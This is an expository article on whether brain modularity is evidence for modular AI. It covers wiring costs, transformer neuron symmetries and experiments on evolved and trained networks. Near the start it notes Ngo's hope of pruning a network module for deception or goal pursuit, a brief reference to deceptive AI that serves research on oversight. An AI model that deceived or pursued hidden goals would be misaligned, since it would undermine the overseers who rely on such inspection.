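# Brain constraints missing from transformers, and whether modular brains are evidence for modular AI

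## The argument from modular brains to modular AI

A system is modular if it is organized into parts that do much of their work separately. Bodies have organs, software has functions and libraries, and the human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces, to speech or to written words. Modern AI systems, like brains, consist of very large numbers of simple units joined by adjustable connections, and some researchers expect training to divide them into specialized parts too. If it does, engineers might be able to study, monitor or remove one part at a time.

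Brains are the best-studied example of a large network that learns, so they provide much of the evidence for expecting AI to be modular. How strong that evidence is depends on why brains are modular. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts, grow from a genome and keep learning while in use. Current AI networks face none of these constraints in the same form.

### Ngo's argument and the locality objection

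The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo set out the argument in a 2021 post, *Emergent modularity and safety*. He wrote that brains and artificial neural networks have enough in common that knowledge of one is often a good starting point for reasoning about the other. Neuroscientists have matched skills such as language use and memory consolidation to particular brain regions, so large artificial networks may also have specialized regions. Ngo focused on emergent modularity, where a single network becomes modular during training, and set aside systems that engineers assemble from several networks, each with its own training objective.

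Ngo cared about this because, if a network had a separable part for deception or for pursuing goals, engineers might be able to set that part's weights to zero and then retrain the network to recover any useful abilities it had lost. He called this module pruning and described much of it as speculative. He also thought the evidence from artificial networks was mixed, since researchers had found small circuits with recognizable functions but also neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

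The starting premise drew the most criticism. The first version of the post held that people should by default expect to understand large networks in roughly the way they understand brains. One commenter answered that networks could resemble brains more than they resemble other machine-learning methods and still need quite different explanations. The commenter thought it would be better to name the specific similarities and ask what each one implies. Ngo compared his default to a base rate, which a forecaster starts from and then adjusts. He softened the opening but kept his original view. The comparison is fair, but a base rate is useful only when the known cases resemble the new one in the factors that produce the outcome.

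Another commenter pointed out that nearby neurons in a brain can communicate faster and with fewer resources than distant ones, which could encourage neighbors to form modules. Standard artificial networks give nearby neurons no such advantage, because each layer is usually fully connected to the next. In a summary of later experiments, the physics and AI research institute IAIFI went further and suggested that geometry may be why brains are modular and artificial networks are not.

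The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq replied to this line of thought in a separate forum debate about why living things are modular. He agreed that physical locality and connection costs contribute to modularity, but argued that they don't fully explain it, because designs on computers are sometimes modular despite having no such locality. He also noted that many early networks mix everything together and outperform designs with a separate part for each subtask. His reply shows that modularity can arise without physical distance, but not how often it does or whether it does in large language models.

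Salatiello (2026) defends a much broader version of Ngo's premise. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* reviews work from neuroscience, evolutionary biology, engineering and machine learning, and concludes that modularity is a computational principle common to brains and AI. The causes of modularity it collects vary, and include environments that change one sub-requirement at a time, training on many tasks, and pressure to keep connections few or short. A language model learns many tasks, but it is much less clear that it is under similar pressure to limit its connections. So finding modularity in many fields does not settle whether its cause in brains also operates in AI.

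### What counts as modular

"Modularity" can refer to two different properties, and people who argue from modular brains to modular AI often conflate them. Structural modularity means that a network is divided into groups of units, with dense connections within groups and sparse connections between them. Functional specialization means that different parts of a network do different jobs, so damage to one part impairs one job and spares others.

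The usual measure of the structural property is the modularity score Q, which gives the share of connection weight that falls inside groups beyond what chance would put there. Let W<sub>ij</sub> be the weight of the connection between units i and j, s<sub>i</sub> the total weight of unit i's connections, and 2w the sum of all these totals. Then

Q = (1/2w) Σ<sub>ij</sub> [W<sub>ij</sub> − s<sub>i</sub>s<sub>j</sub>/2w] δ<sub>ij</sub>

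where δ<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the two units belong to the same group and 0 if they do not. The subtracted term is the weight that a random network with the same unit strengths would put between i and j on average. Placing every unit in one group gives a Q of 0. Two equal groups with no connections between them give 0.5.

A network can have either property without the other. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues describe recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, trained on tasks with shared subtasks. The neurons in these networks can form clusters by activity and by the subtasks they serve, but unlike neurons in the brain's functional clusters, those in each cluster are not strongly connected to one another or located together. A network could also contain two well-separated groups that do exactly the same thing, so finding separate groups of connections does not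 show that the groups have different functions.

Researchers test for specialization using ablation, removing or overwriting part of a network to see what fails. In artificial networks, this often means setting the activity of chosen units to zero or to their average over many inputs. If damage to part A impairs arithmetic but not spelling, that is weak evidence that A specializes in arithmetic, because arithmetic may simply be more easily impaired by damage anywhere. Researchers can rule this out with a double dissociation, in which damage to A impairs arithmetic but not spelling, and damage to B impairs spelling but not arithmetic.

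Even a double dissociation is stronger evidence about functions than about their locations in the brain. *From Action to Cognition* argues that lesion studies have contributed mainly by separating the components of thought, and that many researchers paid little attention to exactly where the damage lay. The philosopher Jerry Fodor likewise did not require each module to occupy a single area. His modules respond to a narrow range of inputs and work quickly and automatically. Ngo's notion of a module is weaker than Fodor's in another respect, since it does not require a module to be closed off from information elsewhere in the system.

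Brains seem to have both specialized regions and many signals shared across regions. The early evidence for specialization came from injuries. In 1861 Paul Broca examined patients with damage to the left frontal lobe and announced that it was the seat of speech, and neurologists have since tied many other specific losses to specific injuries. Imaging shows specialization in healthy people too. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* presents a 14-minute scan that locates regions selective for faces, scenes, bodies, words, speech, language and thinking about other minds, and describes such regions as present in virtually every neurotypical person. Salatiello notes that analyses of brain networks often find communities with dense internal links, joined by hubs. Researchers dispute how far the specialization goes. Fedorenko, Duncan and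 Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, found that Broca's area contains patches specific to language next to patches that respond to many kinds of mental task. Recordings from many regions at once have also found signals where researchers did not expect them. The review *Multiregion neuronal activity* reports signals about ongoing movement in the primary visual cortex, and *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, which sampled 51 regions of the mouse brain, found that neurons throughout it encode licking. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, analyzed more than 50,000 mouse neurons and found that movement signals are widespread but stronger in areas close to the motor periphery.

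### How a transformer works

The transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can run to thousands of entries, and then revises that vector through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 of them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. If r<sub>i</sub> is the stream after layer i, then

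r<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i−1</sub> + a<sub>i</sub> + m<sub>i</sub>

where a<sub>i</sub> is the output of the layer's attention component and m<sub>i</sub> the output of its MLP, short for multilayer perceptron. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, so anything that one layer adds is available to every later layer.

Attention moves information between tokens through several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one and copies information from them in proportion. In "the keys that I left on the table are", a head could carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb.

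The MLP handles each token separately. It multiplies the input vector x by a weight matrix W<sub>1</sub>, adds a constant b<sub>1</sub> to each entry, applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each entry on its own, multiplies the result by a second matrix W<sub>2</sub>, and adds a final constant b<sub>2</sub>. A simple choice of φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of φ are the MLP neurons. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 layers.

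Training begins from random weights. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and a single number, the loss L, records how poor the prediction was. Backpropagation, a method for computing how every weight in a network affects a single overall error, supplies the slope ∂L/∂w for each weight w. Gradient descent then changes each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

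w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step, and the cycle repeats over an enormous quantity of text. Many training recipes also shrink all large weights slightly at each step. Nothing in the standard procedure makes a connection more expensive because the two units it joins are far apart, and within an MLP layer "far apart" has no meaning in any case.

### Why neurons in a layer have no location

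That last claim is provable. Hidden neuron j has a set of incoming weights w<sub>j</sub>, a constant b<sub>j</sub> and a set of outgoing weights a<sub>j</sub>. The output of the MLP is the sum of what its neurons contribute:

y = b<sub>2</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub> φ(w<sub>j</sub>·x + b<sub>j</sub>)

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write networks with one hidden layer in this form, which makes the symmetry obvious because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In a toy layer with two ReLU neurons and the input x = 2, suppose the first neuron has incoming weight 1, constant 0 and outgoing weight 3, so it contributes 3 × 2 = 6. The second has incoming weight −1, constant 5 and outgoing weight 2, so it contributes 2 × 3 = 6. The output is 12, and it stays 12 if the neurons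 swap places and each keeps its own weights and constant.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, state the general case with a permutation matrix P, which reorders the entries of a vector. W<sub>1</sub> becomes PW<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>1</sub> becomes Pb<sub>1</sub>, and W<sub>2</sub> becomes W<sub>2</sub>P<sup>T</sup>, where P<sup>T</sup> undoes the reordering. Because φ applies the same function to each entry separately, φ(Pz) = Pφ(z) for any vector z. The new layer therefore computes W<sub>2</sub>P<sup>T</sup>Pφ(z), which equals W<sub>2</sub>φ(z), the original output. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the number of equivalent orderings has more than 53,000 digits.

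The heads in an attention component can be reordered in the same way. Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two signals together, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extends the matching of reordered neurons to these models. The residual stream has a related symmetry, which Sweeney (2026) confirmed in real models in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*. Sweeney relabeled the coordinates of the stream in seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and adjusted the weights to match. The outputs changed by no more than about 0.0001, which is rounding error, while two deliberately invalid relabelings changed them by about 10 and 106.

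Neurons 12 and 13 of an MLP layer are thus neighbors only in the file that stores the weights. Moving a neuron to the far side of the cortex while keeping all its connections would require much more axon, the fiber that carries a neuron's signals, whereas moving a neuron to another position in an MLP layer requires no extra wiring. Depth is the only partial exception, because layers run in a fixed order and a neuron in layer 5 cannot swap places with one in layer 20.

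So the commenter who raised the locality objection was right about the architecture. The symmetry means that a standard transformer lacks one possible pressure toward modules. Transformers can still be modular, because the score Q depends on which units connect to which, and reordering the units doesn't change it.

### Why single neurons still matter

If neurons can move about so freely, one might suspect that they are arbitrary units, like the grid lines on a map. For the residual stream, this is close to the truth. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, mixing all its coordinates together, and rotate the surrounding weight matrices to compensate without changing the model's behavior. (In many models this first requires folding some scaling factors into those matrices.)

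MLP neurons do not allow this, because φ acts on them one at a time. For example, two ReLU neurons with inputs (1, −1) produce the outputs (1, 0). Suppose the inputs are instead rotated by 45 degrees before the ReLU and rotated back afterward. The rotation turns (1, −1) into (√2, 0), the ReLU leaves that unchanged, and the reverse rotation returns (1, −1), so the layer computes something different. Unlike a general rotation, reordering the neurons before an elementwise nonlinearity and restoring their order afterward leaves the output unchanged. Researchers say that MLP neurons form a privileged basis, a set of directions that the architecture singles out. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) therefore uses the word "neuron" only for values that come directly out of an elementwise nonlinearity, not for coordinates of the residual stream.

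A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron does, but one neuron may do several things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. "Module" can therefore mean two things. A unit-level module is a set of neurons devoted to one function. A subspace module is a set of directions in the network's activity devoted to one function, even if every neuron takes part in several functions. Suppose one function raises the activity of two neurons together, along the direction (1, 1), and another raises the first neuron's activity while lowering the second's, along (1, −1). Zeroing either neuron damages both functions, but removing the direction (1, 1) from the pair's activity erases only the first function.

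Transformers have plenty of room for separation of this second kind. Elhage and colleagues note that an attention head usually works in a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write to different parts of the stream without interfering. There is also evidence for separation of the first kind. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) accounts almost completely for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with about 200 MLP neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel et al., 2026), co-authored by Bushnaq, reports small groups of neurons in the base version of that model that recur across many prompts.

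The classic brain evidence is mostly about unit-level modules. Lesions destroy cells, and scanners measure activity in small blocks of tissue, so neither method is well suited to detecting two functions that use different directions in the activity of the same cells. Someone who reasons from brains to AI should therefore expect unit-level modules, if anything. Subspace modules in a language model would match the brain evidence less closely than they first appear to.

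### How much brain modularity can tell us

Ngo's inference rests on an assumption about why brains are modular. Brains and large AI models both have to cope with a varied world, so if the variety of tasks makes brains modular, it should push AI models toward modularity too. But some constraint that AI lacks might have made brains modular anyway. In that case, brains would be modular whether or not task demands matter, so their modularity would be weak evidence about AI.

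An illustrative calculation shows how much turns on this. The numbers are invented. Let T be the hypothesis that task demands alone suffice to make a large learning system modular, and start with a probability of 50% for it. If T is true, let brains be modular with probability 0.95. If T is false, brains could still be modular because of their biological constraints, and suppose first that this has a probability of 0.9. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

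P(T | brains are modular) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

The discovery that brains are modular moves the estimate by about one percentage point. If the biological constraints had only a 0.2 probability of producing modularity, the same formula would give about 0.83, because a modular brain would be unlikely unless task demands made it modular. If that probability were 0.5, the formula would give about 0.66.

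The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who starts at 20% ends at about 21% in the first case and 54% in the second. The evidence does not count against T in either case. If the locality objection succeeded completely, the estimate would return to its starting value. That would remove one reason to expect modules in AI without giving a reason to expect their absence. Evidence from artificial networks themselves could then move the estimate in either direction.

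The calculation treats task demands and biological constraints as rival explanations, which may be an important simplification, because the two may well work together. As Bushnaq described it, a network that can have only a limited number of connections has to keep the most necessary ones. Some features of the world are more entangled with each other than others, so the remaining connections will tend to reflect those groupings. In that case the constraint makes the network divide, and the task determines where. A system that faced the same tasks without the constraint might never divide.

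### Five constraints and three questions

Five constraints on brains are plausible candidates for the role. Brains are wired in three-dimensional space, where long connections take up more room than short ones and need more material and energy. Their energy supply is limited, which makes it hard to keep many neurons active at once. A genetic developmental plan lays down regions and major pathways before most learning from experience begins. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, appear to change by local learning rules, which use only the signals available at the synapse, whereas backpropagation gives every weight in a transformer information about one overall error. Animals learn in sequence over a lifetime, so new learning risks damaging old skills, while a language model mostly trains on a shuffled mixture of data.

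Each of these calls for the same three questions.

1. Does the constraint cause modularity in brains?
2. Does adding it to a simulated network cause modularity there?
3. Does frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, have the constraint or an equivalent?

The first question is the hardest to answer directly, because real brains have all five constraints at once and no experimenter can raise an animal without one of them. Simulation partly makes up for this, since a researcher can train two networks that differ in a single constraint and compare their structure. But a result in a small network shows only that the constraint can produce modules, and brains may have acquired theirs in some other way. Strong answers to these two questions raise the 0.2 in the calculation toward 0.9, which weakens the brain evidence for T.

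The answer to the third question can reverse the practical conclusion. Suppose a constraint produces modularity in brains and in simulations, and frontier models turn out to operate under an equivalent constraint, such as a penalty for moving data between chips. Brains would then be informative about AI whether or not T is true.

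## Wiring costs in three-dimensional brains

The axons that carry signals between neurons take up space, require material to grow, and use energy for maintenance and signaling. A longer axon also delivers its signals later unless it is thicker, and a thicker axon takes up more space. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) point out in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that all these wiring costs rise with both the number of connections and their length. The human brain makes up about 2% of body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy. Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, attribute much of that energy use to building and maintaining connections.

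Most research in this area simplifies wiring cost to total length. *Surface Optimisation Governs the Local Design of Physical Networks* (2025) argues that the material needed to build a physical network depends on its full three-dimensional shape.

### Why local groups save wire

If 100 units each send a connection to every other unit, each needs 99 connections and the network needs 9,900. If the units instead form four separate groups of 25, each unit needs only 24 connections and the total falls to 2,400. Another 100 connections, spread evenly between the groups, let them exchange information. The network then has 2,500 connections, about a quarter of the original number, and a modularity score Q of 0.71. The same four groups in the fully connected network would score about zero. If each group also occupies its own region of space, most of the connections are short.

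Dividing a network into separate groups saves more connections as the network grows. A thousand units need 999,000 connections if each connects to every other, but 24,000 if each connects only to the others in its group of 25.

However, a network can save just as much wire without having any groups. Suppose the 100 units form a ring and each one connects to its 12 nearest neighbors on each side. This also takes 2,400 connections, all of them short. The ring looks the same from every position, so it has no natural boundaries, but dividing it into four arcs of 25 units gives a Q of 0.49. A preference for short connections can produce a high modularity score in a network with no real modules, which makes much of the evidence from brains harder to interpret.

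### Signal delays and white matter

In *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, Wen and Chklovskii (2005) worked out how far the need for fast signals could explain the brain's layout. Gray matter contains neurons' cell bodies, synapses and local wiring. White matter contains long-distance axons, many wrapped in myelin, a fatty sheath that speeds up signals.

Their calculation starts with a local circuit of n neurons, in which the wires of any two neurons pass close enough to form a synapse. In thin local wires without myelin, signal speed rises only with about the square root of the wire's diameter. Very thin wires are therefore slow, while very thick ones push the neurons apart and lengthen every path. The best diameter is close to the size of a synapse. A circuit of this kind has room for about n² synapses, so its volume grows as n² and its width as the cube root of that.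 The average delay t then follows

t ∝ n<sup>2/3</sup>

With realistic values for synapse size and signal speed, the delay reaches about a millisecond at around 10,000 neurons. Wen and Chklovskii take this as the longest delay a local circuit can tolerate, and a circuit of that size is about as large as a cortical column, a small vertical block of cortex. Connecting all the roughly 10 billion neurons in the human cortex this way would produce delays of several seconds. If each neuron instead has many local connections and one long axon to another part of the brain, signals on the long axons take about 20 milliseconds.

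The long axons create a new problem, because they push local neurons apart wherever they run through gray matter. Thickening the local wires cannot make up for this, since their speed rises more slowly than their diameter. Bundling the long axons into separate tracts keeps them out of the way, but neurons beside a tract then have to reach around it to find enough local partners. Balancing these two effects gives the best width R for a block of gray matter:

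R ~ n<sup>7/9</sup> d<sup>5/3</sup> / D<sup>2/3</sup>

Here n is the number of local neurons that each neuron could connect to, d is the diameter of local wires, and D is the diameter of long axons. With n = 10,000 and both diameters at 1 micrometer, R is about 1,300 micrometers, which Wen and Chklovskii round to a predicted cortical thickness of about 1 mm.

The prediction agrees with anatomy as well as the method allows. The derivation ignores numerical factors close to one, so it is reliable only to within an order of magnitude. The same formula gives about 0.3 mm for patches of gray matter in the rat's neostriatum, a structure deep in the brain, and about 8 mm for the gray core of the spinal cord. Both are close to the real sizes. The theory does less well on the mouse cortex, which is a smooth sheet, whereas the theory favors gray matter with tracts running through it for a brain that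 small.

This is good evidence that physical space shapes the brain's layout, but not much evidence about specialization. Wen and Chklovskii assume that each neuron has one distant target and many local partners, which they treat as its nearest neurons. Nothing in their model makes neighboring blocks of gray matter do different jobs.

### Larger brains have more local wiring

If space favors local wiring, the effect should be stronger in larger brains, where the same pattern of connections would need longer axons. Two studies have tested this by comparing species. Both used diffusion MRI to infer the routes of nerve fibers from the movement of water in tissue. This method can miss real connections and produce false ones.

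Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate*, compared 14 primate species, from the Senegal galago, with a cerebrum of 2.6 cubic centimeters, to humans, with 905. They divided the cortex of each hemisphere into 50 regions and found 52% of the possible connections between regions in the galago, compared with 31% to 37% in the great apes, including humans. Connections shorter than a fifth of the brain's length made up 36% of the total in the galago, 41% in chimpanzees and 60% in humans. The trend was not smooth, since the night monkey had only 29%, and half of the species were each represented by only one animal.

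The bundle joining the two hemispheres was also smaller relative to the cortex in larger brains. The galago has 1 square centimeter of bundle cross-section for every 90 square centimeters of cortex, while humans have 1 for every 211. Larger brains also had more clustering, so two regions connected to the same third region were more likely to be connected to each other. Ardesch and colleagues did not measure modules, though, and the ring described above also has high clustering.

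Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, did measure them. They scanned the preserved brains of 201 mammals, ranging in volume from less than 0.1 to about 1,600 cubic centimeters, and divided each brain into 200 regions. They searched for modules by maximizing Q at about 500 levels of detail, and recorded how often each pair of regions was in the same module.

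Larger brains had denser connections within modules, with a rank correlation of 0.47 between density and brain volume. In every animal, regions close together were more likely to share a module, and this tendency was stronger in larger brains (a correlation of −0.44 between volume and the link from distance to shared membership). The longest 5% of connections were also more likely to join different modules in larger brains. Related species tend to have similar brain sizes, which could have produced these patterns by itself. When Puxeddu and colleagues controlled for relatedness, some correlations weakened but all remained significant.

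Larger mammalian brains have better-defined and more compact modules, as wiring costs would predict, but the direction of cause is less clear. Puxeddu and colleagues suggest that evolution may have placed regions with related functions close together to save wiring, or that nearby regions may have connected first and become similar in function afterward. Physical space would create the modules only in the second case, while in the first it would determine where they go but something else would create them. The study also could not match regions across species, so it does not show whether the modules in larger brains are more specialized.

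Another problem with using Q here is that it can be high even in networks with no designed modules. In *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks*, Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues (2017) built artificial networks in which the chance of a connection depended only on distance. These scored higher on Q than networks built with two or four modules. Puxeddu and colleagues checked their module results by shuffling which regions belonged to which module, but this does not remove the effect of distance.

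Betzel and colleagues controlled for distance by changing the formula for Q. They replaced the connections expected in a random network with those expected from distance, and applied the new score to a network of 1,014 regions based on scans of 30 adults. Modules still appeared, but they were different ones, spread across the brain and joined by long connections. A preference for short connections therefore explains some of the human brain's modularity but leaves a substantial part unexplained.

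### Evolving networks with a connection cost

Comparisons between species cannot isolate the effect of wiring costs, because large and small brains differ in many other ways. Clune and colleagues tested this effect directly by evolving simulated networks with and without a cost on connections.

The task used an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to determine whether both sides contained an object. The task splits into two halves because a network can classify each side separately and then combine the results. Each network had up to 23 units, including the inputs and the output, and was given all 256 possible patterns.

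Clune and colleagues evolved networks under two conditions, running each 50 times for 25,000 generations. Each run began with 1,000 random networks. The better networks left more copies in the next generation, and random mutations added connections, removed them or changed their strengths. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other, it also favored networks with a lower connection cost, although this affected only about a quarter of selection decisions.

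| Median result | Performance alone | Performance and low connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The modules often matched the structure of the task. In 56% of runs with a connection cost, the most modular division of the network put the left and right inputs in different groups, which never happened without the cost. In a second experiment, shown in the last two rows of the table, Clune and colleagues took networks that had mastered one version of the task and switched them to the other. Both versions need the same judgments about each side, so a modular network only has to change how it combines them.

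To see why the cost had this effect, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found both modular and non-modular networks that performed perfectly, so selection for performance alone did not favor modular ones. But the lowest-cost networks that performed perfectly were all highly modular, so selection for lower cost pushed evolution toward them.

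The main version of the experiment penalized networks for the sum of the squared lengths of their connections, after placing the internal units wherever they would make that sum smallest. A second version penalized the number of connections, regardless of length, and modularity rose in much the same way. The second result matters more for AI because it shows that a network can become modular without any physical distance, as long as there is a penalty for each connection.

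Clune and colleagues also gave the networks a task that needed information from all eight pixels together and did not divide into parts. The connection cost still raised Q, though by less than before. Penalizing connections can therefore make a network look modular even when the task gives its modules no separate jobs to specialize in.

*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) later found that connection costs also lead to hierarchy, where a network solves a problem by solving its subproblems in turn. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* reports clearer modules in a network trained with a wiring cost than in one trained without it. But *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) found that recurrent networks evolved to forecast chaotic systems were accurate only within a particular range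 of modularity, and that evolution reduced connection cost only within that range. The task, rather than the connection cost, seems to have determined how modular these networks were.

### What wiring costs do not explain

If saving wire were the only pressure on brains, they would have almost no long connections. Bassett and colleagues measured how far the human brain is from that extreme. They mapped connections among 1,000 brain regions in five volunteers. Then, keeping the regions in place, they used an algorithm to rewire them with the same number of connections but the shortest possible total length. The average connection length was 4.55 in the real network, 2.17 in the minimal one and 10.88 in a randomly rewired one. Human brains thus use much less wire than random wiring would, but about twice the minimum.

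The extra wire supports a richer pattern of connections. Bassett and colleagues estimated the dimension of each network, which measures how quickly the number of outside connections grows with the size of a block of the network. A simple three-dimensional grid has a dimension of 3. The human network had about 4.5, and rewiring it for minimum length reduced this to 2.3. A computer chip and the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* showed the same compromise, with wiring that was economical but not minimal. Bassett and colleagues suggest that brains evolved with the extra wire because richer connections allow more complex processing. That is plausible, but they did not test what either brain would lose with less wire.

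Some evidence of this trade-off comes from flies. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compared a model based on the fly's real visual wiring with randomized versions. The real wiring was close to the best possible for its cost, but versions that ignored biological limits could be more accurate. Wiring costs therefore seem to limit the fly's visual system, and more good designs would be available to a system without them.

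Rubinov (2016), in *Constraints and spandrels of interareal connectomes*, tested whether wiring costs predict which modules a brain has. He generated networks with the same total wiring cost as a real mouse or fly brain but otherwise random connections, and compared their modules with the real ones. On a scale where 1 means identical modules, the match was 0.43 for the mouse and 0.48 for the fly. Networks with the shortest possible wiring matched better, at 0.68 and 0.62, but they used unrealistically little wire. When Rubinov fixed the total connection weight inside each real module and the total weight at each region, the match rose to about 0.85. That figure mainly shows how high a score his method can reach, because those networks had information about the real modules built in. The scores of 0.43 and 0.48 show that a brain could have the same wiring cost as a real one but quite different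 modules.

*C. elegans* provides a more detailed test, because researchers have mapped every connection in its nervous system. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* (Pan, Chatterjee and Sinha, 2010) analyzes the 279 connected neurons that control nearly all of the worm's behavior. The best division had six modules and a Q of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for networks with randomized connections. If short wiring explained these modules, each should occupy its own part of the body. Neurons in the same module did tend to be near each other, but 7 of the 15 pairs of modules showed no significant separation in space. Grouping the neurons by ganglia, which are physical clusters of neurons, gave a Q of only 0.20.

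Pan and colleagues also checked whether the worm balances short wiring against fast communication, but randomized networks could match its communication efficiency, measured by the number of steps between neurons, with much less wire. This held for two measures of wire, one that probably overestimates the true amount and one that underestimates it. Shared cell ancestry did not account for the modules either.

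Pan and colleagues conclude that the need to process information probably shaped the modules. As support, they note that the worm's circuits for feeding and exploration, two closely related behaviors, share no neurons but are spread across the modules in similar proportions. However, they argue mostly by ruling out other explanations, so a cause they did not consider could be responsible. The worm may also be a poor guide to large brains, since Puxeddu and colleagues found that space constrains modules less in smaller mammals.

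These results are compatible with earlier findings that wiring economy predicts the positions of the worm's neurons well. Given a set of connections, evolution seems to have placed the neurons to keep those connections short. This doesn't explain why the neurons have those connections, and modularity depends on the connections. The influence of distance also varies within a brain. *Inferring Latent Geometries in Weighted Spatio-Functional Networks* (2026), which analyzed all 139,255 neurons in a fly's brain, found that the wiring of regions that integrate many kinds of information depends little on physical distance.

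### Are connection costs a general cause of modularity?

Modularity is common in living things, including in systems such as gene regulation that have no wires. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks connection costs could plausibly be a major cause of modularity in the human brain, but he doubts that they are the main cause across biology. If these costs were important, he argues, connections should consume a large share of an organism's resources. That may be true of the human brain, but a bacterium, for example, needs few resources to make its signaling molecules. He also argues that connection costs produce modules only when they are carefully balanced against benefits. If the costs are too low they have no effect, and if they are too high the network loses connections it needs. He thinks a cause that depends on such a balance is unlikely to explain something so widespread,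 and he finds changing goals a better explanation.

His first reason doesn't weaken the argument about brains. The second applies to brains too, and the experiments by Clune and colleagues only partly answer it. Their results held when the penalty on connections influenced every selection decision instead of a quarter of them, which suggests that the balance need not be very precise. But their algorithm keeps networks with many different trade-offs between the penalty and performance, so it doesn't need a single weight for the penalty. An engineer who adds a fixed penalty to a training objective does have to choose a weight, and could easily set it too low or too high.

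### A system without distances

A transformer layer has no physical distances between its units, so any modularity that brains owe to short wiring gives no reason to expect modules there. However, Clune and colleagues got modules by penalizing only the number of connections, regardless of their length. Standard transformer training has no such penalty. It often shrinks large weights, but shrinking a weight almost to zero normally doesn't reduce the amount of computation a layer does. A training method that penalized the number of connections could recreate part of the pressure that brains are under.

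In the earlier calculation, the strength of the brain evidence depended on the probability that brains would become modular even if task demands alone were not enough to make them so. The scaling studies and the evolved networks suggest that 0.2 is too low. But 0.9 is hard to justify from wiring costs alone, because some modules in humans and *C. elegans* remain after accounting for distance. With a value near 0.5, brains would still be modest evidence for modular AI. The remaining modules are the part of the brain evidence most likely to apply to a system without distances, unless another biological constraint produced them.

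## What happens when trained networks pay for distance

Clune and colleagues made networks more modular by penalizing connections, but their networks evolved, whereas transformers learn by gradient descent. Several groups have since added a penalty for distance to networks trained by gradient descent. If artificial networks fail to become modular because they lack physical space, this penalty should make them modular.

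A network can reduce a penalty on distance in two ways. It can become more modular by changing its connections, or what its units compute, so that distant units need to exchange less information. It can also place units that already work together side by side, which doesn't change the computation or make the network more modular.

One way to tell a changed network from a rearranged one is to imagine shuffling the positions of the units after training while keeping all their connections. The modularity score Q, the effects of ablation and the size of the circuit that performs a task would stay the same, so a distance penalty that changes any of these has changed the network itself. A measure of how closely similar units cluster on a map would fall sharply, so a high value may reflect only rearrangement.

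### Spatially embedded recurrent networks

Achterberg and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, gave each of a network's 100 units a fixed position on a grid of 5 × 5 × 4 points. The networks are recurrent, so a single matrix W holds the strengths of the connections among the units. Training minimized

L = L<sub>task</sub> + γ Σ<sub>ij</sub> |W<sub>ij</sub>| D<sub>ij</sub> C<sub>ij</sub>

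where L<sub>task</sub> is the error on the task and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Each connection adds its strength |W<sub>ij</sub>|, multiplied by the straight-line distance D<sub>ij</sub> between the two units and by their communicability C<sub>ij</sub>. Communicability measures how easily signals can spread between two units along all possible routes. A follow-up by Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, computes it as

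C = e<sup>A</sup> = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

where A is the weight matrix, rescaled to limit the influence of unusually strong connections. A covers direct connections, A² covers routes with two steps and A³ routes with three. The growing divisors make longer routes count for less.

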